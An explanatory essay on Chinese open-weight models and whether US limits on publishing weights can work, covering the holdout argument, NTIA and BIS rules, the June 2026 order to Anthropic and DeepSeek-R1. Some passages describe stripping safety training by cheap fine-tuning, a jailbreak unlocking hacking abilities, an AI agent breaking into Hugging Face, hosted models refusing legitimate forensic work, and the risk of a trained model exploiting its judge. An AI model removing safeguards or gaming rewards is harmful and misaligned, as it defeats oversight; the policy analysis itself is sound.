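# Chinese open-weight AI models and whether US restrictions on publishing weights can work

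## Open weights, weight restrictions and the holdout argument

A large language model is a long list of numbers and a fairly short program that does arithmetic on them. The numbers, called weights or parameters, determine how the model continues a piece of text. A developer trains the model by adjusting the weights repeatedly until it predicts its training text well. A model has open weights when the company puts them online for anyone to download and run. DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies do this with models that come close to the best American ones, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep their strongest models on servers they control. During 2026 the US government and American technology companies have argued over whether the law should stop American developers from publishing weights. A weight restriction is a legal bar on publishing or exporting weights, as distinct from a company's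 voluntary decision to withhold them. Much of the dispute is about whether a weight restriction could achieve anything while Chinese developers continue to publish theirs.

Companies and newspapers often call open-weight models "open source". *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), an article in the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, acknowledges that for AI the phrase mainly means open weights. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) defines an open-weight release as one that makes the trained parameters available, without implying anything about the training data, training code or licence. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, notes that Chinese developers mostly keep their data and training code private. An outsider can therefore run and alter a DeepSeek model but cannot rebuild it.

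### Downloading a model and using one as a service

Most people use AI through a website, an app or an API (a connection that lets other software send requests). The model runs on a company's servers, and its weights never leave the company. The company can therefore check who its customers are, watch for misuse, close accounts or withdraw the model, and a government can impose restrictions through the company. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, reports that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence before any foreign person could use two of its Claude models. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

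A downloaded model runs on the user's own machines, so its developer can't see how it is used, which attracts many users. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes a case from July 2026 in which an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a New York company that runs a website for sharing models. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with hosted commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. They finished the work with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own servers, without sending the evidence to an outside company.

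Open weights are free to download, but running a large model costs money. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Beijing company Moonshot published on 4 November 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. CafeF's *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?* (2026), a Vietnamese news report, says that the download is 1.56 terabytes and that running the model takes a server with about eight of Nvidia's specialised processors. Commey found that Moonshot recommended at least 64 such processors for Kimi K3, an earlier model with the same number of parameters. Smaller models need less hardware. The American company OpenAI released two open-weight models, called gpt-oss, in August 2025, and the smaller one needs 16 gigabytes of memory, which a good home computer has.

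### Why publication is final and safeguards come off

A company can fix a fault in a hosted model for every user at once. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with the larger gpt-oss model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI could remove the file from its own page, but existing copies would still work and their holders could keep sharing them. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's AI testing body, likewise warns that open weights can spread harmful capabilities irreversibly.

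Publishing a model's weights also weakens its safeguards. Some safeguards are filters outside the model that scan requests and answers for dangerous content, and anyone running the model themselves can leave these out. Others are in the weights. Late in training, developers teach the model to refuse by showing it examples of dangerous requests followed by refusals. This changes what the model tends to do with its knowledge but removes little of that knowledge. Someone who has the weights can then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples, this time with dangerous requests followed by helpful answers. Fine-tuning of this kind takes a tiny fraction of the computing used to train the original model.

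*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which Qi and colleagues broke a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than 20 US cents. The method worked on both Llama-2, an open-weight model from Meta, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they accessed through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service. Hosted models are therefore also exposed if customers can fine-tune them, but the company can inspect the training examples and shut the account.

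Researchers have tried to make weights that resist this treatment, with modest results so far. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in an update to an international expert review, reported that fewer than 100 examples are enough to reverse the known techniques. A year later, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) said that current safeguards still typically fail against the range of changes a user can make to the weights. Casper and colleagues think developers can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning laborious. They see more promise in keeping dangerous material out of the training data, so that fine-tuning has less to unlock. Filtering experiments have markedly reduced what models know about biological weapons risks, but one team found filtering ineffective with gpt-oss. Nobody yet knows whether filtering can help against hacking, because attackers and defenders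 need much the same knowledge.

Not every download is a threat. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove a model's safeguards, and identifies the few who are highly motivated as the concern.

### Training compute, mixture of experts and distillation

Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. Regulators use it as a stand-in for capability because they can estimate it before anyone tests the model. The largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI cited by ChinaTalk.

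A mixture-of-experts model uses only a small part of itself to process each piece of text. ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview, which the Chinese search company Baidu released in November 2026, has 280 billion parameters and uses 14 billion of them at a time, according to Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips*. The design needs less computation, which suits developers who are short of chips, but it also means that training compute can understate how capable such a model is.

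Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It does not require the stronger model's weights, because a developer can send a hosted model many questions and train on the answers. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites fear of distillation as one reason the leading American companies do not publish even their older models.

### The Chinese developers

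The Chinese companies mentioned most often are DeepSeek, which publishes the V and R series; Alibaba, which publishes the Qwen models; Moonshot, which publishes the Kimi models; and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, which publishes the GLM models. MiniMax and Baidu also publish weights. Z.ai and Moonshot used to release less, and *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes their move towards open release. The models have grown very large. According to *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and Qwen3.8 has 2.4 trillion.

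### The holdout argument

A holdout is a country whose developers keep publishing weights that another country restricts. If China is a holdout, many people conclude, American restrictions are futile. Gomes thinks it unlikely that any one jurisdiction can contain the spread of open-weight models by acting alone. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, an essay from the summer of 2026, adds that a halt to American releases would turn the world's users towards Chinese models. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft and some two dozen other companies and groups warned lawmakers, in a letter that CNA's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* reports, against early restrictions that would "drive innovation overseas". These writers differ in what they want done, but they share a line of reasoning with three premises and a conclusion:

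1. A US weight restriction binds only US developers.
2. Chinese developers publish the weights of comparable models.
3. Users can switch to the Chinese models at little cost.
4. Therefore the restriction leaves the world's access to the capability unchanged.

Someone can accept all of this and still think open weights are dangerous. The argument is about what an American rule would change, so it would apply equally to a capability that everyone agreed should not be released.

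The holdout argument relies on the premise that a US rule binds only US developers. That is close to trivial as a statement about jurisdiction, but the argument also requires that the rule have no indirect effect on what Chinese developers can build and publish. It would have one if they depended on American weights or on methods that American developers publish with them. *International AI Safety Report 2025* observes that techniques do pass between open and closed developers. Other American measures also reach Chinese developers, through the chips they buy and the hosted models they might distil. Commey notes that chip controls may slow the training of future models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained.

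Whether users can switch cheaply depends on who they are and what they use now. Public weights make switching easier because any company with servers can offer the same model. The Manhattan Institute argues that competition among these hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), however, finds that switching costs are substantial, citing the many customers who still pay several times the price of an open model. But those customers are staying with a closed service. A firm that already runs an American open-weight model on its own machines has less to change if it switches to a Chinese one.

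Even that firm may face obstacles. It needs enough processors for the new model. It may also need a contract, since CafeF reports that very large operators must reach an agreement with Moonshot before using Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its government may also ban the model, as Australia did with DeepSeek's products on federal government systems in February 2025. A criminal needs the processors too, but is unlikely to be deterred by the licence or a ban. The premise could therefore hold for the people a restriction is meant to stop but fail for many others whom it only inconveniences.

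The remaining claim is that Chinese developers publish comparable models. It has to be true in the future as well as today, so it depends on the companies' plans and on Beijing, whose commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on some weights in October 2026, in a notice known as Announcement 48. It also has to be true for the capability being restricted. Commey uses "adequate substitute" to mean adequate for a specified capability over a specified period. A model might replace another for finding software flaws but not for breaking into a network unaided, even if the two had equal average scores on a set of tests.

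Above all, whether models are "comparable" depends on when they are compared. Suppose an American developer would publish a model's weights in January, and a Chinese company publishes an equally capable model in July. A rule that stopped the American release would have kept the capability out of public hands for six months, even though the two models are comparable in August and the premise looks true by then. The usual measure here is the capability lag, the time between a leading model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. A restriction can cause a delay shorter than the lag. If the American developer had meant to keep its model closed until May anyway, the rule would account for only two of the six months, and it would account for none if the developer had never meant to publish.

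Commey models the waiting time by giving each group of users a rate λ, the yearly rate at which its members obtain an adequate substitute when the original is restricted. Theft, distillation and foreign releases all add to this rate. If the rate stays constant, the average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance that a member still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). Publishing the original at once therefore adds q × e^(−λt) to the group's expected capability at that date, where q is how useful the model is to the group. Commey's starting values, which are illustrations and not measurements, are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders with few resources. After one year, publication would add about 0.39q for the adversaries and 0.50q for the defenders. For casual wrongdoers with no other source, the rate is near zero and publication adds almost all of q, though a free Chinese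 download would raise their rate. Access is "unchanged" only if e^(−λt) is close to zero for every group by the date that matters to the rule-maker.

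## What the United States has restricted, and what it has left free

The American weight restriction in the holdout argument is still mostly hypothetical. The federal government considered one in 2024 and decided to wait. In January 2025 it adopted export controls on weights but exempted published weights, and it abandoned the controls before companies had to comply. Its most forceful intervention, a June 2026 order to Anthropic, concerned hosted models whose weights were private. Much of the debate has been about proposals, such as Senator Josh Hawley's bill of early 2025.

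### The decision to monitor open weights

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI asked the Commerce Department to study models with widely available weights and recommend a policy. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce agency that advises the president on communications policy, carried out the study. It received 332 public comments and published its recommendations in July 2024 in the report *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, broadly trained model that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons.

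NTIA decided to count only marginal risk, meaning the risk that open weights add to what people can already do. To count, a risk had to meet three conditions:

1. It is greater with open weights than it would be if developers of such models kept the weights private.
2. It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines or much smaller AI models.
3. It comes from future releases, over and above the weights already in circulation.

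NTIA considered the third condition most relevant to proposals for restricting weights. This condition does not distinguish between American and foreign weights, so if a Chinese company has already published a model that can do something dangerous, an equally capable American release poses little marginal risk. NTIA still wrote that the existence of one unsafe model is no reason to distribute another. But it accepted the core of the holdout argument, that the risks will persist whatever the United States does if other countries able to build these models leave them unrestricted. It also worried that a restriction could push investment and talent abroad.

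The test is hard to apply in time. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so their results provide little evidence about what the next release would add. NTIA acknowledged that the evidence for a restriction might arrive only after the dangerous models had been released. Its partial solution was to use closed models to anticipate what open ones would later do, and to measure how far open models lagged behind, which it called the "policymaking runway".

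NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out later. It advised the government to monitor the risks, set thresholds in advance, and intervene if the marginal risks substantially outweighed the benefits. Interventions, according to NTIA's *Recommendations*, could range from allowing public access only to hosted models to barring public distribution of a model. NTIA thought existing export law might provide the authority, though it did not examine the question in detail. It also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks, and that the effect of any restriction would depend heavily on whether other countries adopted similar ones.

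### The AI Diffusion rule and control number 4E091

Six months later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, did restrict some weights. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion rule, mainly limited how many advanced AI chips other countries could buy. The rule also added entry 4E091, which covered only the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models, to the list of technologies that need an export licence.

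According to the law firm WilmerHale's guide to the rule, *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), the entry covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. BIS believed no existing model had reached this level but expected the most advanced ones to do so soon. A company would have needed a licence to send covered weights to any foreign country, and BIS would normally have refused one for countries outside a favoured list. Companies headquartered in a favoured country could have used an exemption if they met security conditions. The aim was to keep private weights from reaching adversaries, for instance through a data centre in a third country.

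4E091 did not cover published weights. Gomes quotes BIS's explanation that the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish without a licence "currently outweigh the risks". The word "currently" left BIS room to change its position.

BIS also exempted any closed model less powerful than the most powerful published one, measured by the number of training operations. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* confirms that this applied even to closed models above 10^26 operations. If the largest published model had taken 3 × 10^26 operations to train, a closed model that took 2 × 10^26, twice the nominal threshold, would have been exempt. The National Law Review describes the threshold as rising as more powerful models are published.

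BIS did use the holdout argument's reasoning for this exemption. In a passage Gomes quotes, BIS wrote that anyone planning to use advanced AI against the United States would have "no incentive to divert" the weights of a weaker closed model, because a better one would be available for free. Gomes objects that this creates a ratchet, since each stronger open release removes more closed models from control. WilmerHale's account of the exemption includes no condition on the publisher's nationality, so a Chinese release would presumably have counted.

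No Chinese release would have moved the threshold, though, because a published model had to exceed 10^26 training operations to affect it, and in October 2026 ChinaTalk knew of no Chinese model estimated to have done so. A Chinese mixture-of-experts model could therefore have matched a closed American model on every test, and the American model would still have needed a licence. BIS had accepted that substitutes matter, but it measured them by training compute, which would have missed the Chinese ones.

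The rule was also written to cover some foreign developers. According to WilmerHale, BIS extended 4E091 to weights produced abroad if the developer had trained them on certain chips or computers subject to American export law. On paper, a Chinese company that trained a large enough closed model on Nvidia chips would have needed an American licence to export the weights, though it could have published them without one. It is unclear how BIS would have enforced this against a developer in China.

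### Rescission and the AI Action Plan

Companies did not have to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule until 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced in BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it was withdrawing the rule. According to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told enforcement officials not to apply it. The Commerce Department promised a formal notice of rescission and a replacement.

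It is less clear whether the rule was formally repealed. Its official record lists a planned rescission, but in June 2026 Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) still described it as subject to a policy of non-enforcement. The difference between repeal and non-enforcement might matter to a company with private weights, but it does not affect one that wants to publish its weights, because 4E091 never covered published weights.

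The administration then went from leaving open weights alone to encouraging them. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House argued that open models have geostrategic value because they could become global standards in parts of business and academic research. It left the decision to publish with the developer, but asked federal agencies to support open models, partly by improving researchers' access to computing power. It also assigned NTIA to promote open models among small and medium-sized businesses. The plan was a statement of policy, so this or a later administration could depart from it without changing any law.

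### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

Less than a year later the Commerce Department issued the order that led Anthropic to switch off two of its models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* calls it the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) points out, so outsiders know about it mainly from Anthropic, lawyers and the press.

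The order was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for particular transactions. Commerce had often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually about specific customers. This one was far broader. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence for any export, re-export or domestic transfer of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

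Anthropic and the government appear to have disagreed about how serious the danger was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no details of the security concern, but that the company understood the government to be worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round the model's safeguards. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had found a few minor software flaws, all already known. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same, which is an argument from marginal risk applied to closed models. Press accounts cited by Mayer Brown describe a more serious jailbreak that unlocked the model's full hacking abilities, such as finding unknown flaws and writing working code to exploit them. The public record doesn't show which description is right.

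Lutnick's letter cited two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers considered three things about the letter new:

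- Commerce appeared to treat the AI model itself as a controlled technology, where the Diffusion rule had covered only weights.
- It treated using a model over the internet as an export. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no software or technology changes hands, and Congress was still considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access.
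- It imposed a worldwide requirement under a regulation written for particular countries.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the letter struck down, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

The order lasted 18 days. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

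Kitson (2026), in *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge*, reports that critics said at the time the episode would help Chinese open-weight developers. Kitson also mentions Lindy, an American start-up that had moved all its traffic to DeepSeek, but it did so to cut costs, so its case is not evidence that the order drove customers away.

The order changed who could use two hosted models but did not affect which weights anyone could download. Its legal theory could still matter for open weights, because if Commerce can restrict a model by private letter, without first writing a public rule, it might try to stop a planned open release the same way. Whether that would be lawful depends partly on how export law treats publication.

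### The "published" exclusion and free speech

US export regulations generally do not apply to technology or software that has been published, meaning made available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. Posting it on an open website counts. Requiring a licence to export a paper that any foreigner can read online would make little sense, and the exclusion also lets scientists publish without asking permission. BIS relied on this existing definition when it wrote 4E091. WilmerHale cautions that an open-weight model counts as published only if its licence terms allow it, so a model whose developer limits redistribution might still be controlled.

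A company may need a licence to send a closely guarded, powerful model to a data centre in another country, but it needs none to publish the same model's weights for everyone, including the adversaries the controls are meant to stop. A weight restriction under export law would have to close this gap by narrowing the exclusion or requiring a licence before publication.

The government imposed similar restrictions in the 1990s, when it treated posting encryption software online as an export. Programmers and academics challenged the rules as a violation of the First Amendment right to free speech, and some commenters told NTIA that the same right would cover publishing model weights. Their best precedent is probably *Junger v. Daley* (2000), brought by a law professor who wanted to put encryption programs on his website. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code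 because programmers use it to exchange ideas. If weights are speech too, requiring a licence to publish them would be a prior restraint, a rule that makes speakers get the government's permission in advance. American courts are especially suspicious of such rules.

Weights are not much like source code, however, because no person writes them and nobody can learn an idea by reading through trillions of numbers. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech, but still upheld an order against posting it because the law was aimed at what the program did. The government would presumably defend a weight restriction on similar grounds, arguing that its concern is what the model does when someone runs it. Opponents could answer that researchers study weights directly to find out how models work, and need to share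 them to check each other's results.

It is uncertain how a court would decide. The comparison with *Corley* seems stronger for a narrow rule, such as one covering models that tests show can carry out serious cyberattacks, than for a ban on publishing any model above a compute threshold, because the broader rule would also stop a great deal of harmless publication.

### State law and voluntary withholding

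None of these federal measures forbids American developers from publishing weights. State laws are harder to be certain about, but California's SB 53, the best-known state law on advanced models, doesn't forbid it either. SB 53 uses the same 10^26 threshold as the Diffusion rule, as ChinaTalk notes, and requires developers above it to publish safety information and report serious incidents. Several states have banned DeepSeek from government devices, but those bans don't restrict the publication of weights.

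American companies nevertheless choose to keep their strongest models closed. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, only to selected organisations, although no law required this. The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that its successor, Mythos 5, was available at launch only to partners in Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend important software. That launch came before the June order. Fable 5 was available to all users as a hosted service, but Anthropic kept its weights private too.

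Some withholding is harder to classify. In June 2026 OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners at the government's request, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that he did not think the process was optimal. An executive order earlier that month had set up a voluntary arrangement in which, as Sobhan describes it, developers offer certain models to the government up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. A company can legally decline such requests, but it might hesitate to after what happened to Anthropic.

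A ban on publishing weights would not affect models like Mythos Preview, whose weights are not published. It would affect companies that release weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and its immediate effect would depend on how capable their next open models would have been. Those models may be much less capable than the best ones in American data centres.

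## DeepSeek-R1 and the American debate of 2025

On 20 January 2025, a week after the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion rule, DeepSeek published the weights of R1. R1 is a reasoning model, so it writes out a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI had previewed the first well-known reasoning model, o1, four months earlier and kept its weights private. DeepSeek (2025) claimed that R1 performed on a par with o1. The company released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and sell the model with almost no conditions. Over the following year, supporters and opponents of American restrictions both cited R1 as evidence for their positions.

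DeepSeek released six smaller models on the same day as R1. It made them by distillation, fine-tuning existing open-weight models on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from an intermediate version of R1. Four were based on Alibaba's Qwen models and two on Llama models from the American company Meta. According to a copy of the model card on the site of Modular, a software company, the six keep the licence terms of the models they came from. If an American rule had kept Llama private, DeepSeek would have lost the starting point for the two Llama-based models, but it could still have built R1, which it trained from its own model.

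### How DeepSeek trained R1

That model was V3, a mixture-of-experts model whose weights DeepSeek had published in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them at a time. DeepSeek first trained it to predict text from web pages and e-books, using 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). A model at this stage may have the knowledge to solve a hard problem, but it rarely works through one carefully.

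DeepSeek changed this with reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards a model's successful attempts so that similar ones become more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the model, describes a cycle that DeepSeek repeated 10,400 times:

1. The model writes 16 solutions to each of 32 questions in subjects such as mathematics and programming.
2. A program checks every solution by a fixed rule. It compares a mathematical answer with the known one, or runs the model's code on test cases. It also gives credit for setting out the reasoning and the answer in the required format.
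3. The program works out each solution's advantage, A = (r − m)/s, where r is the solution's reward and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the 16 rewards for that question.
4. The program adjusts the weights to make solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, within limits that stop the model from changing too abruptly.

Suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right solution has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The model learns from the differences between its own attempts, so nobody has to show it how to solve the problem. DeepSeek chose not to have another AI model judge the answers to these questions, because the model in training might learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

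DeepSeek trained one version, R1-Zero, only in this way and tested it on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. During training, the share of problems the model solved on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers to each problem, the score was 86.7%. The model's solutions grew much longer, and it went back to check its own steps more often. The word "wait" hardly appeared in its early solutions but became frequent after about 8,000 cycles.

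V3's training text ran to July 2024, several months after the AIME contest, so it may have included some of the problems. DeepSeek removed passages that matched test questions but acknowledged that its filter could not catch paraphrases. Leaked problems could explain only part of the result, though, because V3 had been trained on the same text and scored 15.6% before reinforcement learning.

R1-Zero was awkward to use because it mixed English and Chinese in the same solution and wrote poorly on general subjects. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to V3 and fine-tuned it on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. It then ran reinforcement learning again, with an extra reward for keeping to one language, and fine-tuned V3 on the 800,000 examples it also used for the smaller models. A last round of reinforcement learning included rewards for answers that other models judged helpful and harmless.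 R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, barely better than R1-Zero. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests how well a model responds to general requests, R1-Zero scored 24.7% and R1 scored 87.6%. The later stages therefore mostly made the model pleasant to use, and the mathematical ability came from the simple cycle of attempts and checks.

DeepSeek published its training method along with the weights, which matters for a weight restriction because any developer with a strong base model and enough computing power could try the method. In *dario amodei on deepseek and export controls*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter quoted the team behind the ARC-AGI reasoning tests as calling R1-Zero "significantly more important than R1".

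### What the $5.6 million figure covers

News reports often said that DeepSeek had built R1 for less than $6 million. The figure comes from *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and refers to V3. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. Almost all of this was for the initial training on text, which took 2,048 chips a little under two months.

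The calculation covers one successful training run at an assumed price. It leaves out salaries, the cost of buying the chips, and the earlier research and failed experiments. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, pointed out these omissions in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay he published in the week after R1's release. He cited reports that DeepSeek had about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the same generation, worth around a billion dollars, though he could not be certain the reports were true. If they were, the training run used about 4% of the company's chips.

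DeepSeek gave a separate cost for R1 in a revised version of its paper, which Nature published in September 2025. The extra training took 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same rental price, bringing the total with V3 to about $5.9 million. The $294,000 excludes preliminary experiments that DeepSeek ran on a smaller model with older chips.

Outsiders can't fully check these numbers, but the one for V3 is at least plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas for training compute to estimate that a model of V3's design would need about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million chip-hours DeepSeek reported. The FLOP estimate is about a thirtieth of the 10^26 threshold in the AI Diffusion rule, so the rule would not have controlled V3 even if DeepSeek had kept it private.

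DeepSeek's run was cheap beside some American ones. Meta used 30.84 million hours on faster H100 chips to train the largest version of Llama 3.1. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) rates that model as no better than V3. But Amodei argued that the saving was roughly what the industry should have expected. He estimated that the cost of a given level of performance was falling about fourfold a year, and judged V3 about a factor of two behind the best American models on the same scale. On those assumptions, a model like V3 should cost around an eighth as much to train as American models from a year earlier. Amodei put the cost of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at "a few $10M's". If that means $30 million, V3 cost about a fifth as much.

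Amodei also expected American companies to make similar savings soon, and at least OpenAI seems to have done so. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) puts the training of the larger gpt-oss model, released in August 2025, at 2.1 million H100 hours. That is fewer hours than V3 took, though on a better chip.

### Two readings of R1

On 27 January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%. Many investors seem to have concluded that if good models needed so little computing, AI companies would buy fewer chips. Amodei found the fall "baffling". He argued that when training becomes more efficient, companies spend the savings on stronger models, because a stronger model is worth much more. Nvidia's shares had more than recovered by that summer.

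Amodei used the same reasoning to defend export controls on chips. If each chip can now do more, a rival loses more capability for each chip it is denied. He predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that building it would take millions of chips. DeepSeek reportedly had tens of thousands. It had probably bought some of them before the United States banned their sale to China in October 2023, others were still legal, and some had very likely been smuggled. Amodei thought that China could hide purchases of tens of thousands of chips but not millions, so well-enforced controls might leave only the United States and its allies with the most powerful systems.

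Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and keeps its own weights private, so Amodei had a commercial interest in the outcome. His argument is also narrow, because controls that start to matter at a million chips can't prevent a company with a few thousand from training and publishing something like R1. The controls might keep China from taking the lead, but that would not help a government worried about what people can already do with open weights.

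*Rethinking LLM Advancement* drew almost the opposite lesson from V3. It treated the model as proof that export controls cannot completely prevent a country from developing models near the frontier, because better training methods can make up for some of the missing hardware. It also quoted DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Supporters of the controls could quote the same remark, since it suggests that the bans were slowing DeepSeek down, even though they had not stopped it.

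Amodei and his critics were arguing about chips, and neither position settles whether Americans should publish weights. Someone could favour strict chip controls to slow Chinese developers and also want American companies to compete with those developers by publishing more models. The Trump administration adopted roughly this combination in its AI Action Plan.

### The Hawley bill and the House committee

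Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, wanted to cut the connections between the two countries' AI industries altogether. Nine days after R1's release he introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*. Senator Hawley's office, in *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, presented it as a response to DeepSeek and spoke of "cutting China off from American ingenuity". The bill would have prohibited:

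- importing AI technology from China, or exporting it to China;
- American companies from carrying out AI research in China or with Chinese companies;
- American companies from investing in Chinese AI development.

According to PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, the bill would also have barred academics from knowingly working with Chinese "entities of concern" or passing them research information. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the Secretary of Commerce as the enforcer.

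The bill could have worked as a restriction on open weights, though it was not written as one. Commentators pointed out at the time that its import ban might make it a crime for an American to download R1. Its export ban might also have covered American open releases, since people in China can download files from public websites. A court would have had to decide whether publishing a model for everyone counts as exporting it to China.

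In *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, Gupta and Reddie (2025) objected that the sweeping bill risked stifling American innovation and damaging the technical lead it was meant to protect. The bill would also have done little about R1 itself, because people around the world already had copies and an American import ban would not have stopped anyone elsewhere from using or sharing them. It had a better chance of slowing later Chinese models by denying their developers American research and money. R1 is mixed evidence for that approach, because DeepSeek used American chips and Meta's open weights but had its own base model and published its own training method. The bill did not advance. In August 2026, PolicyRisk still listed its status as introduced.

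In April 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report accusing DeepSeek of sending Americans' data to China and shaping its service's answers to suit the Communist Party. The committee also concluded that DeepSeek had very probably distilled American models and had used Nvidia chips covered by export controls. It called for broader controls on chips and better enforcement.

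The concern about data applies to DeepSeek's app and website, not to weights that a company runs on its own servers, though the model may still give politically slanted answers there. A government could therefore ban the app without restricting the weights. The committee's findings support that policy more strongly than they support stopping Americans from publishing their own models.

### gpt-oss

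R1 also changed the discussion inside OpenAI, which had not published the weights of a major language model since GPT-2 in 2019. On 31 January 2025, Sam Altman wrote in a public Q&A on Reddit that he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source and needed a different strategy. He added that not everyone at the company agreed, and that this was not its highest priority. OpenAI released the two gpt-oss models that August. Altman's answer suggests that R1 contributed to the release, though it was probably not the only cause.

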